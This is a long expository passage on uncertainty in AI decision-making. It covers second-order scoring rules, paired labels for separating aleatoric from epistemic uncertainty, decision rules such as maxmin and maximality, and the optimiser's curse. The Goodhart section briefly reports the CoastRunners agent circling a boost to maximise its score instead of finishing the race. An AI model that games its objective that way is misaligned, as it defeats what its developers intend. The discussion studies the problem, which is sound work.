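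A single penalty for the whole sample works better, and the figures from their simulation are consistent with its use. The learner's uncertainty then shrinks as tosses accumulate, but not always to the right level. They measured uncertainty by entropy, on a scale where a flat distribution scores 9.97 and a single point scores 0. After 100,000 tosses, Bayes' rule with a flat prior would leave an entropy of about 2.7 for a fair coin and about 1.5 for a coin that lands heads 5% of the time. With the Brier score, the simulated learner came close to 2.7 when λ was 0.5 and 1.5 when λ was 0.1. The designers would need to know the coin's bias to choose the right λ, but the learner is still trying to discover that bias.

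With the logarithmic loss and λ = 1, a single penalty for the whole sample reproduces Bayes' rule exactly. But the system's initial uncertainty then comes from the prior its designers chose, and training has not taught the system how uncertain to be.

### Why no loss on single outcomes can do better

No loss for second-order predictions can be strictly proper, so even a better-designed one cannot reward honest predictions in the way that the Brier score rewards honest probabilities. This follows by a short argument from the definitions in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2023), which examined whether such a loss could exist.

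Suppose a system believes Q, with mean m, and reports R. Let L(R, yes) and L(R, no) be the losses for the two outcomes. For any particular p, the expected loss is p × L(R, yes) + (1 − p) × L(R, no). Averaging over Q replaces p with its mean, which gives

m × L(R, yes) + (1 − m) × L(R, no).

The expected loss depends on Q only through its mean. Suppose Q₁ puts all its weight on p = 0.5, while Q₂ puts half its weight on p = 0 and half on p = 1. Both have a mean of 0.5, so every report has the same expected loss under either belief. If L were strictly proper, reporting Q₁ would have a lower expected loss than reporting Q₂ for a system that believes Q₁, and a higher one for a system that believes Q₂. Both can't be true, so L cannot be strictly proper, whichever L is chosen.

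Bengs and colleagues state a stronger theorem for classification, that certain broad kinds of loss cannot be proper, let alone strictly proper. One kind consists of nearly continuous losses that are lower for one report than for another exactly when the first gives the actual outcome a higher mean probability. This part of the theorem seems to be wrong as stated. For a yes-or-no question, the Brier score of the mean of Q meets the condition, and it is proper because an honest report gives the lowest expected loss, although it ties with every other report that has the same mean. The proof requires a belief whose mean m is positive but below a certain bound. For this loss the bound is m/2, and no positive m is below m/2. The published version keeps the preprint's condition but adds to its conclusion that the results "do not completely exclude existence".

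The correction makes little practical difference. A proper loss on single outcomes can exist, but it does not reward the system for reporting the spread of Q honestly. Q₁ and Q₂ have the same average loss, so a system trained this way could report either complete knowledge or complete ignorance of a coin without penalty.

Human forecasters have the same problem. A weather forecaster paid according to the Brier score gains nothing by revealing whether a 50% forecast rests on decades of records or on a guess. The limit applies to anyone whose reports are scored on single outcomes, but not to every optimiser, because a system can form second-order beliefs without such a score. Bengs and colleagues conclude that this kind of learning has to be Bayesian and so needs a prior, which will influence how uncertain the system is.

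A prior brings back the risk that a wrong model will make confident errors. Johnson and colleagues fitted several standard methods to a large artificial data set whose true probabilities varied smoothly in some places and sharply in others. An ensemble (several separately trained networks whose disagreement measures uncertainty) and a Bayesian method with an unsuitable prior both became highly confident even where they fitted badly. A network trained with a second-order loss gave high uncertainty estimates in a region that it fitted well.

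### Two labels for the same case

The impossibility argument assumes that the system receives one outcome per case. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) uses an example from radiology to show what a second outcome adds. A model predicts from X-rays whether a doctor will say the bone needs a cast. For one large group of scans, it always predicts a 50% chance.

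There are two possible explanations. Every scan in the group may be ambiguous, so that any doctor has a 50% chance of recommending a cast. Alternatively, every scan may be clear to doctors, with half needing a cast and half not, but the model cannot tell them apart. If each scan has only one label, half the labels are "yes" in both cases, so no amount of such data will show which explanation is correct. This limit applies to every method of learning, whether or not it optimises anything.

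If two doctors label each scan independently, the data look quite different:

| True probabilities in the group | Both say yes | They disagree | Both say no | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for every scan | 25% | 50% | 25% | 0 |
| 0 for half the scans, 1 for the other half | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0.25 |

The covariance is the share of pairs in which both doctors say yes, minus the square of the share of single labels that are yes. For a scan with probability p, both doctors say yes with probability p², so the covariance across the group is the average of p² minus the square of the average of p, which is the variance of the true probabilities. Researchers can therefore use doctors' labels to estimate how much the scans differ from one another, even though nobody observes the probability for any scan.

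An ordinary strictly proper loss can then train the system, because the system now predicts which of the four possible pairs will occur. If it treats the second group like the first, it gives each pair a probability of one quarter, and its logarithmic loss is 1.39 per scan, compared with 0.69 for the correct prediction.

Bengs and colleagues suggested that a meaningful second-order loss would need a sample of true probabilities, and that such data cannot exist because each case has only one true probability. Pairs of labels avoid this objection by measuring a slightly different quantity, which is how much the true probability varies among cases that the model treats alike. A group of cases does contain many true probabilities. This quantity may be more useful to an optimiser, since it shows how far the model's probability is likely to be from the true one.

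### Training a model to cheat

Johnson and colleagues train a model to predict one expert's answer to a question and then, given that answer, to predict a second expert's. They compare the second step to a student copying from a neighbour, which helps only a student who doesn't already know the answer. If the model's probabilities are already correct, the first expert's answer adds no information about the second's, so a change in the model's prediction means it lacked some information about the case.

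The amount of cheating gives a variance. Let p₁ be the probability that the model first gives to an answer, and p₂ the probability that it gives to the same answer after seeing it once. The estimated variance is

p₁ × (p₂ − p₁).

For the ambiguous X-rays, the probability of a second "yes" after a first is still 0.5, so the variance is 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0. For the clear ones, a second "yes" is certain after a first, so the variance is 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25.

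Johnson and colleagues prove that this variance is correct on average whenever the model's predictions about pairs are calibrated. The variance also limits how often the model's probability can be far from the true one. If the variance is 0.0005, for example, the two are within 0.1 of each other in at least 95% of such cases. For yes-or-no questions, a separate set of paired labels can correct these limits when the model is badly calibrated, without any assumption about the form of the true probabilities. Like the guarantee of conformal prediction, the corrected guarantee is an average over cases, so it can fail for a small group.

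The researchers tested the method on CIFAR-10H, a collection of 10,000 images, each labelled by more than 50 people. The task was to predict what share of people would choose each label, and the researchers compared each method's estimated variance with its actual squared error. An ensemble of eight networks estimated a variance of 0.014, but its squared error was 0.053. The better of two models trained on pairs estimated 0.054, close to its squared error of 0.052, and it identified the images as accurately as the ensemble.

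The researchers then made the task harder by scrambling the centre of each image and adding extra classes. The ensemble's error nearly tripled to 0.148, but its estimate of that error stayed at 0.014, so a user who relied on the estimate would have had no warning of the increase. The pair-trained model estimated its error at 0.153, and its actual error was 0.150.

In a language experiment, the researchers trained a small model to make true statements about the digits of π, such as "That's an even number". The training data covered early digits far more often than late ones. Dividing p₁ by p₂ gives a measure of confidence, and in theory the share of false statements should be no more than one minus this ratio. For a statement about the 2,506th digit, which the model had not learned, the ratio was 0.094. The limit usually held when the researchers grouped the model's statements by confidence.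 Discarding low-confidence statements let them keep more answers, with a smaller share of them false, than the other methods they tried. But the ratio sometimes exceeded 1, which is impossible for a calibrated model, and it occasionally reached 10,000 or more, mostly when the model had produced a garbled sentence. The measure could therefore fail on very unusual outputs, where a warning may matter most.

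In a third experiment, an agent learned to cross a frozen lake by imitating experts who always knew which patch of ice was unsafe. The agent could see the patch only half the time, and plain imitation would have taught it to cross at random when it couldn't. The researchers trained it on pairs of expert routes that avoided the same patch, and had it reject any route for which the ratio differed from 1 by more than 0.05. The agent then took the short cut across the ice when the patch was visible and went round the lake when the patch was hidden. It had never seen an unsafe crossing in training, but it could learn from the pairs that the experts' routes depended on something it could not see.

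### More than two labels

Pairs of labels reveal the mean and variance of the true probabilities, but not their whole distribution. Suppose half the scans in one group have a probability of 0.3 and half have 0.7. In another group, 84% of scans have a probability of 0.5, 8% have 0 and 8% have 1. Both groups have a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.04, so pairs of labels look identical, as do sets of three. The groups differ only once each scan has four labels, when all four are "yes" for 12.4% of scans in the first group and 13.25% in the second. The original impossibility argument applies for any fixed number of labels, because with k labels per case the expected loss depends only on the averages of p, p² and so on up to pᵏ.

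Ahdritz and colleagues call a predictor higher-order calibrated if the distribution it gives for a case matches the true distribution of probabilities among all cases that receive the same prediction. Its estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are then correct on average for that group. Measured by p(1 − p), the total uncertainty is 0.25 for both groups of X-rays in the table. It is all aleatoric in the group where every scan is ambiguous and all epistemic in the group where every scan is clear to doctors.

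This ideal would require unlimited labels, but the error shrinks as the number of labels per case grows. For yes-or-no questions, Ahdritz and colleagues prove that a predictor perfectly calibrated on sets of k labels has an error of at most 1/√k. Their measure counts each difference in probability twice, once for "yes" and once for "no", so 100 labels per case guarantee an average error of no more than five percentage points. Few hospitals could get 100 doctors to read each scan. But some common measures of uncertainty, including p(1 − p), need only the mean and variance of p, so two labels per case are enough to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty.

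Designers can also add the method to an existing model. They group cases that receive the same prediction, collect several labels for each case in a sample from each group, and replace the prediction with the distribution they observe. Ahdritz and colleagues prove a bound by which about 1,015 scans with two labels each are enough to estimate one group's distribution of label pairs to within an average of five percentage points, with 95% confidence. This requirement applies to each group separately, so a rare group may never have enough scans. Ahdritz and colleagues report that their methods gave useful decompositions on real image-classification tasks.

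### Where a second label can exist

Repeated labels are easy to get when the label is someone's judgement. Several radiologists can read one scan, and several annotators can label one photograph. Engineers who train a small model to imitate a large one can ask the large model the same question as often as they like.

In these cases, the method measures the gap between the model and the people or system it imitates, not the gap between the model and the truth. If every radiologist misses a certain kind of hairline fracture, their labels will agree, and a model that has learned to predict them will correctly report low uncertainty about what radiologists would say, even though the bone is broken.

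The labels also have to be independent. Suppose every scan in a group is ambiguous, but the second radiologist sees the first one's report and copies it 40% of the time. Both then say yes for 35% of scans instead of 25%, and the covariance is 0.10 instead of 0. The ambiguity of the scans would then look like a gap in the model's knowledge.

Many outcomes that matter for safety happen only once. Ahdritz and colleagues give health outcomes as an example, since surgeons cannot repeat an operation on the same patient to see how often it succeeds. Pairing each patient at random with another from the same group doesn't help, because the two outcomes are independent and their covariance is zero whether the patients face equal risks or very different ones. Pairing patients who closely resemble one another can reveal some of the variation, but only if similar patients have similar risks, which the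 labels cannot establish. The treat-or-refer system could therefore learn from paired labels how well it predicts doctors' diagnoses, but not how well it estimates an individual patient's chance of surviving treatment.

Repeated labels also provide no information about cases unlike those in training. In Young's example, two labels for each case in region 0 would be independent coin flips. A model that extended this pattern to region 1, where a hidden bit fixes every label, would report 50% with a variance of zero and so misclassify its own ignorance as chance. So a system that relies on paired labels still needs a way to detect unfamiliar inputs.

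### Scoring an interval instead of a number

Another way to express ignorance is to forecast an interval, such as "between 30% and 70%", without giving a distribution over the values inside it. Scoring against single outcomes cannot elicit honest intervals either. Any rule for scoring an interval must assign it two losses, one if the event happens and one if it doesn't. Suppose we score precise forecasts with the Brier score, under which a forecast of 0.5 loses 0.25 either way.

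If reporting the interval incurs a loss of 0.30 whatever happens, nobody should report it, because a forecast of 0.5 always does better. If the loss is 0.20, a forecaster who is sure that the probability is exactly 0.5 does better by pretending to be unsure. If it is 0.25, the two reports always score the same, so the forecaster has no reason to prefer the honest one.

Giving the interval different losses for the two outcomes doesn't help. Let a be its loss if the event does not happen and b its loss if it does. If √a + √b is at least 1, the precise forecast √a (or 1, if √a is larger) does at least as well as the interval in both cases. If √a + √b is less than 1, someone with a precise belief can expect a lower loss by reporting the interval instead. No pair of losses avoids both problems, and a similar argument works for the logarithmic loss. Designers can still build a system that reports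 intervals, but they have to set the width using something other than a score on single outcomes.

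## Choosing when no single probability is justified

The evidence may support only an interval, such as "between 85% and 98%", but the expected-utility formula requires a single probability. Economists, statisticians and engineers have therefore developed rules that use the whole interval. Much of the debate about these rules starts from a thought experiment with an urn.

### Ellsberg's urn

An urn contains 120 balls. Forty are black, and the other 80 are red or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball, and a winning bet on its colour pays 10. Ellsberg (1961) argued in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* that many reasonable people do not follow Savage's axioms in situations like this. They would rather bet on black than on red, but they would also rather bet on "red or yellow" than on "black or yellow".

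Preferring black to red implies that black is more probable. Preferring "red or yellow" to "black or yellow" implies the opposite, because yellow pays the same under both bets. No set of probabilities fits both choices. Both preferred bets have known odds. Black wins one time in three, and "red or yellow" wins two times in three.

This pattern violates Savage's sure-thing principle, which requires anyone comparing two options to ignore the states in which both pay the same. Ellsberg nevertheless considered the behaviour "deliberate and orderly". Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, consider it a mistake. In ordinary life, wariness makes sense because a person who offers a bet at unknown odds may have rigged it. They suggest that people carry this habit into experiments where nobody can manipulate the odds.

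Intervals can also be justified without appealing to how people bet. Badings and colleagues describe an autonomous car whose mass is known only to lie between 950 and 1,050 kg. They argue that, without information about which values are more likely, there is no logical justification for putting a probability distribution on the mass.

### Scoring each option by its worst case

The statistician Abraham Wald proposed ranking options by their worst possible outcome, a rule called maximin. In the treat-or-refer example, the worst outcome of treating is −20 and referral always scores −0.5, so the maximin choice is to refer every patient whose diagnosis could be wrong. This holds even at p = 0.9999, because the rule does not use probabilities.

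Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler's maxmin expected utility (1989) keeps whatever is known about the probabilities. The decision-maker starts with a set C of probability distributions and gives each option a the score

V(a) = the lowest value of EU(a) under any distribution in C,

then takes the option with the highest V. For Ellsberg's urn, C contains every distribution in which black has a probability of 1/3. A bet on black scores 3.33 and a bet on red scores 0, because there may be no red balls. "Red or yellow" scores 6.67 and "black or yellow" scores 3.33. The rule reproduces both of the preferences that no single distribution could explain.

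Now suppose the evidence about a patient puts p between 0.85 and 0.98. An ordinary optimiser with a point estimate of 0.95 treats the patient, as before, for an expected score of −0.05. Over the range, the expected score of treating runs from −2.15 to 0.58. A maxmin optimiser judges treatment by the lowest of these scores, −2.15, and so refers the patient.

Engineers call the same idea robust optimisation. In *An introduction to optimization under uncertainty*, Shariatmadar, Wang and colleagues (2022) explain that the designer specifies a set of possible values for each unknown quantity, without probabilities, and looks for the best solution that satisfies the constraints for every value in the set. If the objective also depends on the unknown quantities, the designer optimises its worst case. A robust controller for the car would brake early enough to stop a car of 1,050 kg.

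For a series of decisions, Badings and colleagues describe Markov decision processes in which intervals replace exact transition probabilities. In one example, an action leads to one state with a probability between 0.5 and 0.8 and to another with a probability between 0.2 and 0.4. The two must sum to one, so the probability of the first state is at least 0.6. The optimiser looks for the policy with the highest expected reward under the worst probabilities these constraints allow.

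Efficient methods for this problem assume rectangularity, meaning that the probabilities for each state and action can vary independently of the others. The worst case may then be a car that is heavy whenever it brakes and light whenever a gust hits it, although a real car has one mass.

Distributionally robust optimisation scores each option by its worst expected result over a set of distributions, usually those close to the observed data. A simple version for the diagnostic system would use a confidence interval for p. Suppose 57 of 60 similar diagnoses proved right, a rate of 95%. The Wilson formula, a standard one for proportions, gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.86 to 0.98, and the maxmin choice is to refer. If 1,140 of 1,200 proved right, the rate is the same but the interval is about 0.936 to 0.961. The worst expected score for treating is then −0.34, so the maxmin choice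 is to treat. The decision now depends on the amount of evidence as well as the rate, whereas a point estimate of 0.95 would lead to the same decision in both cases.

Each of these methods scores every option and picks the highest-scoring one, so a system that uses them is still an optimiser. If ordinary expected utility treats a well-supported probability of 0.95 the same as a poorly supported one, that is a limit of one formulation of optimisation.

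### Rules that leave some options unranked

Other rules use the same set of distributions but do not reduce each option to a score. E-admissibility keeps every option that has the highest expected utility under at least one distribution in the set. Maximality removes an option only if one other option has a higher expected utility under every distribution in the set. For the patient with p between 0.85 and 0.98, treating is better when p is above 0.929 and referral is better when p is below it, so both rules permit both options.

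With only two options, E-admissibility and maximality always agree. Troffaes (2007), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, shows how they differ with more. A coin lands heads with a probability between 0.28 and 0.70, and a gambler can choose one of six bets:

| Bet | Pays on heads | Pays on tails | Range of expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.12 to 2.80 |
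| 2 | 0 | 4 | 1.20 to 2.88 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.28 to 2.70 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.25 to 2.30 |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 |
| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | 0.93 to 2.78 |

Bet 5 is the maxmin choice because it is the only bet with an expected payment of at least 2.35 throughout the range. But it is not the best bet for any probability of heads, since bet 2 is better below about 0.41 and bet 3 is better above 0.35. Bet 5 is therefore not E-admissible, but it is maximal because neither bet 2 nor bet 3 is better over the whole range.

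Troffaes thinks this counts against bet 5. A gambler who chooses bet 2 with 20% probability and bet 3 with 80% probability has an expected payment of 2.40 whichever way the coin lands. A gambler using maxmin would also prefer this mixture if it were on the list.

Interval dominance, a rule that Troffaes also examines, removes an option only if its highest expected score is below another option's lowest.

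| Rule | What it maximises | Choice among the six bets | Patient with p from 0.85 to 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | Expected score at one chosen probability | 3, if heads has probability 0.5 | Treat, if p = 0.95 |
| Maximin | Worst outcome | 5 | Refer |
| Maxmin expected utility | Lowest expected score | 5 | Refer |
| E-admissibility | No single score | 1, 2 or 3 | Either |
| Maximality | No single score | 1, 2, 3 or 5 | Either |
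| Interval dominance | No single score | 1, 2, 3, 5 or 6 | Either |

A machine that has to act must choose one option from the list. Its designers could program it to refer whenever referral remains on the list, and for this patient that would give the same result as maxmin. They could also show the list to a clinician, who would learn that the evidence does not settle the choice. As the set of distributions shrinks, the lists from E-admissibility, maximality and interval dominance can lose options but not gain them, so evidence that narrows the set may leave only one option.

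Adding a better option can also make the rules agree. Suppose the system can order the blood test from the earlier example, with a penalty of 0.1. Over the range of p, the expected score is between 0.675 and 0.87 for testing, at most 0.58 for treating without a test, and −0.5 for referral. Every rule that uses the range of p, including interval dominance, therefore selects the test.

### Where the range comes from, and how cautious it makes the system

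One objection to these methods is that they replace an arbitrary probability with an arbitrary set of probabilities. If 570 of 600 diagnoses proved right, the 95% confidence interval starts at about 0.930, just above the threshold for treatment, so maxmin selects treatment. The 99% interval starts at about 0.922, below the threshold, so maxmin selects referral. The designer's choice of confidence level therefore changes the decision for the same patient and the same data.

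Defenders can reply that giving a range of 0.85 to 0.98 assumes less than giving any single number in it, and that a single probability also requires somebody to choose a prior. This is a reasonable defence of the range as a description of the evidence, but a weaker defence of maxmin, because the treatment decision depends entirely on the lower end. A disease missing from the model still causes the same problem, since the true p may then lie below the whole range.

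Worst-case scoring can also give up a large expected gain to avoid a much smaller expected loss. Suppose p lies between 0.92 and 0.999. Maxmin selects referral because treating could have an expected score as low as −0.68. Referral improves the expected score by 0.18 if p is 0.92, but lowers it by 1.48 if p is 0.999.

Designers can soften the rule by rating each option by a weighted average of its lowest and highest expected scores. For this patient, the system then refers only if the weight on the lowest score is above about 0.89. For the earlier patient, with p between 0.85 and 0.98, a weight above about 0.40 is enough. The system is still optimising, but someone has to justify the choice of weight.

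Maxmin refers the decision to a person only when the consequences of referral are known to be tolerable. In an emergency, the delay caused by referral might have a penalty between 0.5 and 4. The worst score for referral is then −4, compared with −2.15 for treatment, so the system chooses treatment.

### When information widens the range

Learning something new can turn a precise probability into a range. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* explains that the usual way to update a set of distributions is to condition each one on the new evidence. This can widen the range whatever the evidence is, which philosophers call dilation.

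Suppose long experience shows that p is 0.95 for a certain group of patients, so a maxmin system treats them. A free test finds a blood marker in half the group, but nobody knows how the marker relates to the disease. The diagnosis might be right for 90% of patients with the marker and 100% of those without it, or the reverse, or anything in between that averages 95%. Whichever result a patient gets, p now lies between 0.90 and 1. The worst expected score for treating is therefore −1.1, so the system refers the patient.

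The wider range is defensible as a description of the evidence. A patient with a known marker result belongs to a smaller group for which nobody has records, and keeping p at 0.95 would require an assumption about what the marker means. The effect on decisions is harder to defend. Before the test, treating scores −0.05, but after any result the system will refer the patient, which scores −0.5. If the system can predict this, it does better by its own standards to refuse the test, even when the test is free.

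Al-Najjar and Weinstein argue that problems of this kind undermine the whole approach. In their main example, a person using the maxmin rule plans to bet on "red or yellow" in Ellsberg's urn, then learns that the ball is not yellow. The probability of black was exactly 1/3 but now lies between 1/3 and 1, while the probability of red now lies between 0 and 2/3. The worst expected payment is 3.33 for a bet on black and 0 for a bet on red, so the person wants to switch to black.

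Economists have proposed several ways to handle the conflict, and Al-Najjar and Weinstein object to each. Someone who doesn't foresee the switch might pay a small fee for the chance to bet on "red or yellow", then switch from red to black on hearing the news. They end up paying for "black or yellow", which they could have had without the fee. Someone who does foresee the switch may refuse to hear the news, like the diagnostic system with the marker.

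Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff instead have the person adjust the set of distributions so that the original plan remains acceptable. In the urn example, this means discarding every distribution that gives red a probability below 1/6. The person's beliefs then depend on the plan as well as the evidence. Al-Najjar and Weinstein imagine someone who can pay 3 in advance to receive 10 if the ball is yellow. After learning that the ball is not yellow, the person bets on red if they paid and on black if they didn't, even though the two situations differ only in money already spent.

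In *Two out of three ain't bad*, Siniscalchi replies that ambiguity forces a trade-off between three things a theorist may want: to allow any attitude to ambiguity, to have each choice depend only on what can still happen, and to have people carry out their plans. A theorist can have any two in full, but not all three. Siniscalchi agrees that paying a fee to end up worse off in every case is irrational, but argues that a person who refuses information is giving up something valuable to commit themselves to a plan. Siniscalchi thinks the embarrassment Al-Najjar and Weinstein feel about this reflects their own preferences, and that no general standard of rationality requires everyone to share it.

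The marker example partly supports this reply. If the system could commit itself to treating the patient whatever the test result, the test would do no harm. Designers can commit a system in this way more easily than a person can commit themselves, by fixing the whole plan before the system starts work. But the system would then treat patients it should refer, judging by its current range of probabilities.

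Another approach restricts the set of distributions so that the conflict cannot arise. Siniscalchi reports that a version by Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider has been the most popular in applications. In robust Markov decision processes, the rectangularity assumption prevents the conflict because the optimiser can work backwards from the last decision and find a plan that will remain optimal later. For the marker, the set would have to include the case in which p is 0.90 after both results. The system would then refer everyone from the start, and avoiding the test would bring no benefit. Its choices would be consistent, but only because the set no longer reflects the well-established fact that p averages 0.95.

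### The Bayesian reply

A Bayesian can argue that none of these methods are necessary. If every value of p between 0.85 and 0.98 is equally likely, the average is 0.915 and treating has an expected score of −0.785, so an ordinary optimiser refers. If the average is 0.95 instead, the designers can make the system risk-averse by giving bad outcomes more weight. With a penalty of 30 for a wrong treatment, the expected score is −0.55, and the system refers again.

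This reproduces maxmin's choice for one patient, but the heavier penalty also applies to a patient whose 0.95 rests on thousands of records. Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Bayes-optimality*, show the difference with boxes of coloured marbles. In one problem, an agent chooses between a certain payment of 0 and a box with known, equal chances of winning or losing 1. In another, the values of the marbles in the box are unknown.

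An agent that dislikes only ambiguity is indifferent in the first problem and avoids the box in the second. A risk-averse Bayesian avoids the box in both. A risk-neutral Bayesian whose prior is symmetric around 0 is indifferent in both. A pessimistic prior doesn't explain Ellsberg's choices either. If an agent avoids betting on a colour because it believes few balls are that colour, it should want that bet when the prizes are reversed, but Ellsberg's subjects still prefer the known odds.

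A prior can make the distinction if the system is averse to uncertainty about the expected score, and not just to bad outcomes. Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji proposed a model of this kind in 2005. Suppose p is equally likely to be 0.92 or 0.98, so that treating has an expected score of either −0.68 or 0.58. One version of their model replaces the plain average of these scores with

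−(1/k) × ln(average of e^(−k × score)),

where a larger k means more aversion to ambiguity. With k = 5, treating scores −0.54 and the system refers. If p is known to be 0.95, the formula leaves the score at −0.05 and the system treats. This makes use of the second-order distribution that ordinary expected utility averages away. Al-Najjar and Weinstein include the model in their criticism, however, because it also violates the sure-thing principle. A Bayesian who adopts it can no longer claim to avoid the conflicts over time.

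### Training agents to avoid the unfamiliar

Grau-Moya and colleagues also trained agents to respond to ambiguity. They first trained 20 neural networks to choose between urns of ten marbles, where green marbles were worth 1, white 0 and red −1. Another network then learned to choose urns using the average and spread of the 20 networks' estimates for each urn. Some of the urns in its training contained blue marbles, which had not appeared in the 20 networks' training, so their estimates for those urns tended to differ.

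The researchers tested the combined agent with yellow marbles, which were new to every part of it. The 20 estimates spread out more as the number of yellow marbles rose. When blue marbles had been worth −1, the agent chose a safe urn of white marbles more often as the number of yellow marbles in the other urn rose. When blue marbles had been worth 1 or 2, it moved towards the yellow ones. In a small simulated room, agents for which new marbles had been bad picked up fewer grey marbles, another unfamiliar colour. They also collected slightly fewer of the valuable green ones, because they had more obstacles to avoid.

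These agents learned to act on their ignorance by maximising reward, so optimisation does not rule out such behaviour. But they learned only whether unfamiliar things had been good or bad in the past. A safety-critical system that met many harmless novelties and few dangerous ones during training could learn to treat novelty as an opportunity. Designers would have to include dangerous novelties on purpose and rely on the next one to cause disagreement in the same way.

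In *Generalized Decision Focused Learning under Imprecise Uncertainty*, Shariatmadar, Yorke-Smith and colleagues (2025) propose using maximin and maximality in decision-focused learning, which trains a predictive model on the quality of the decisions it leads to instead of the accuracy of its predictions. Their method represents unknown quantities in both the objective and the constraints by intervals or sets of distributions. In the abstract, they claim better and more robust decisions on benchmark problems, but the paper contains no experimental results to support this.

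## Why picking the highest score magnifies errors

However a system scores its options, each score is an estimate, and some estimates will be too high. An option is more likely to be chosen if its score is too high, so the chosen option tends to be worse than its score suggests, even when the scoring method is unbiased. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in decision analysis, where analysts estimate the value of several alternatives and recommend the one with the highest estimate.

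### The optimiser's curse

Suppose a system estimates the value of three treatments and picks the one with the highest estimate. Each treatment has a true value of zero, and the errors are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85σ, while the patient still gets a treatment worth zero. The average overestimate rises to 1.54σ with 10 treatments and 2.51σ with 100. The probability that all n estimates fall below x is F(x)ⁿ, where F(x) is the probability that a single estimate does. With 100 treatments, the highest estimate therefore exceeds 2.46σ half the time, although any single estimate does so less than 1% of the time.

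Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that the chosen option's estimate is, on average, at least as high as its true value, even when the options are not equally good. Let i be the option the system chooses and j the option that is really best. The estimate for i is at least as high as the estimate for j, or the system would have chosen j. The true value of i is no higher than the true value of j. The overestimate for i is therefore at least as large as the overestimate for j. The overestimate for j averages zero, because the estimates are unbiased and which option is best does not depend on them. The overestimate for i must then average zero or more.

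The effect is smaller when the options clearly differ. If three options have true values of −σ, 0 and σ, the system picks the best one 73% of the time and overestimates its choice by an average of 0.54σ. The original paper gave 0.22σ because of a simulation error, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected. Shared errors also weaken the effect, because a system that overestimates every treatment by the same amount still ranks them correctly.

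### Why the error is largest where knowledge is thinnest

In the treat-or-refer example, referral has a known score of −0.5. Suppose the only available treatment has a true score of −1 for a certain patient, and the system's estimate of that score has a standard deviation of 0.5. The system wrongly treats the patient if its estimate is too high by more than one standard deviation, which happens 16% of the time. Adding more bad options makes this error more likely. With ten such treatments, there is an 82% chance that at least one looks better than referral. If the standard deviation were 0.125 instead, the chance of a wrong treatment would be only 0.03%, even with ten treatments.

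A system that picks the highest score favours the options with the most uncertain estimates. Suppose ten well-studied treatments and ten poorly studied ones are all equally good, but the estimates have a standard deviation of 0.1 for the well-studied treatments and 1 for the others. A poorly studied treatment will have the highest estimate more than 99% of the time. Learned scoring functions have the same weakness, because their errors tend to be largest far from the training data, and a wide search for high scores will include those regions.

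### Goodhart's law and errors in the objective

More data on each treatment would make the estimates more precise, but wouldn't help if the objective measured the wrong thing. Goodhart's law is that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives the example of a system that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. It maximised its score by circling to hit the same boost repeatedly, and never finished the race.

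Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that there will always be some gap between what developers intend and what a trained system does. Even with a perfect objective, the system's loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by the sum of three errors:

- Approximation error arises because the system cannot represent the ideal function exactly.
- Estimation error arises because training uses limited data. An image classifier may learn to associate insects with foliage, for instance, and then fail to recognise an insect on another background.
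- Optimisation error arises because training stops before it finds the best parameters.

None of these errors can be negative, so the system fully satisfies its objective only if all three are zero, which does not happen in practice. The objective is also imperfect, because nobody can write down everything people want.

Maier and colleagues combine this argument with mathematical results by El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Majka on training that selects for ever higher measured scores. Selection keeps improving the true value if very large errors are rarer than very large true values. If very large errors are more common, selection can stop helping or make the result worse without limit. Developers cannot tell in advance which case they face or where the harm begins. Maier and colleagues infer that general-purpose AI systems need a principled limit on optimisation, such as stopping training early or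 restricting what the model can represent.

Maier and colleagues' premises do not show how likely the harmful case is. An error can be greater than zero but tiny, and the mathematical results cover only particular families of distributions. They judge the harmful case a "plausible default" because an objective for a general-purpose system leaves so much unspecified, but they do not prove this. Their proposed limit is also hard to set, because nobody can tell whether it is low enough if the breaking point cannot be located in advance.

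### When a wrong objective does little harm

An imperfect objective can be safe to optimise if its errors are small everywhere. Suppose the objective U is within ε of the true value V for every policy. Let a be the policy that is best according to U, and b the policy that is really best. Then

V(a) ≥ U(a) − ε ≥ U(b) − ε ≥ V(b) − 2ε.

The first and last steps use the limit on the error, and the middle step holds because a has the highest score under U. The system therefore loses at most 2ε, however hard it optimises. If the scores in the treat-or-refer example are wrong by no more than 0.1 for any policy, the chosen policy is at most 0.2 worse than the best.

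When there are few options, designers can sometimes establish such a bound by checking each one. They learn much less from testing a sample of a large space of plans. If they test 10,000 random plans and find no error above 0.1, they can be 95% confident that no more than about 0.03% of all plans have a larger error. With a billion possible plans, that could still be 300,000. A plan chosen at random would probably not be one of them, but a system that searches for high scores is likely to find any whose scores are far too high.

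### Discounting uncertain scores

Smith and Winkler recommend combining each estimate with a prior. Suppose the true values of treatments vary around zero with a standard deviation of τ. The corrected score is then

estimate × τ² / (τ² + σ²),

so less reliable estimates shrink more. With τ = 0.5, an estimate of 0.8 with σ = 0.1 becomes 0.77, while an estimate of 1.5 with σ = 1 becomes 0.30. The system now prefers the well-studied treatment. If the prior is right, the curse disappears, because the corrected score is the expected true value given all the data that led to the choice.

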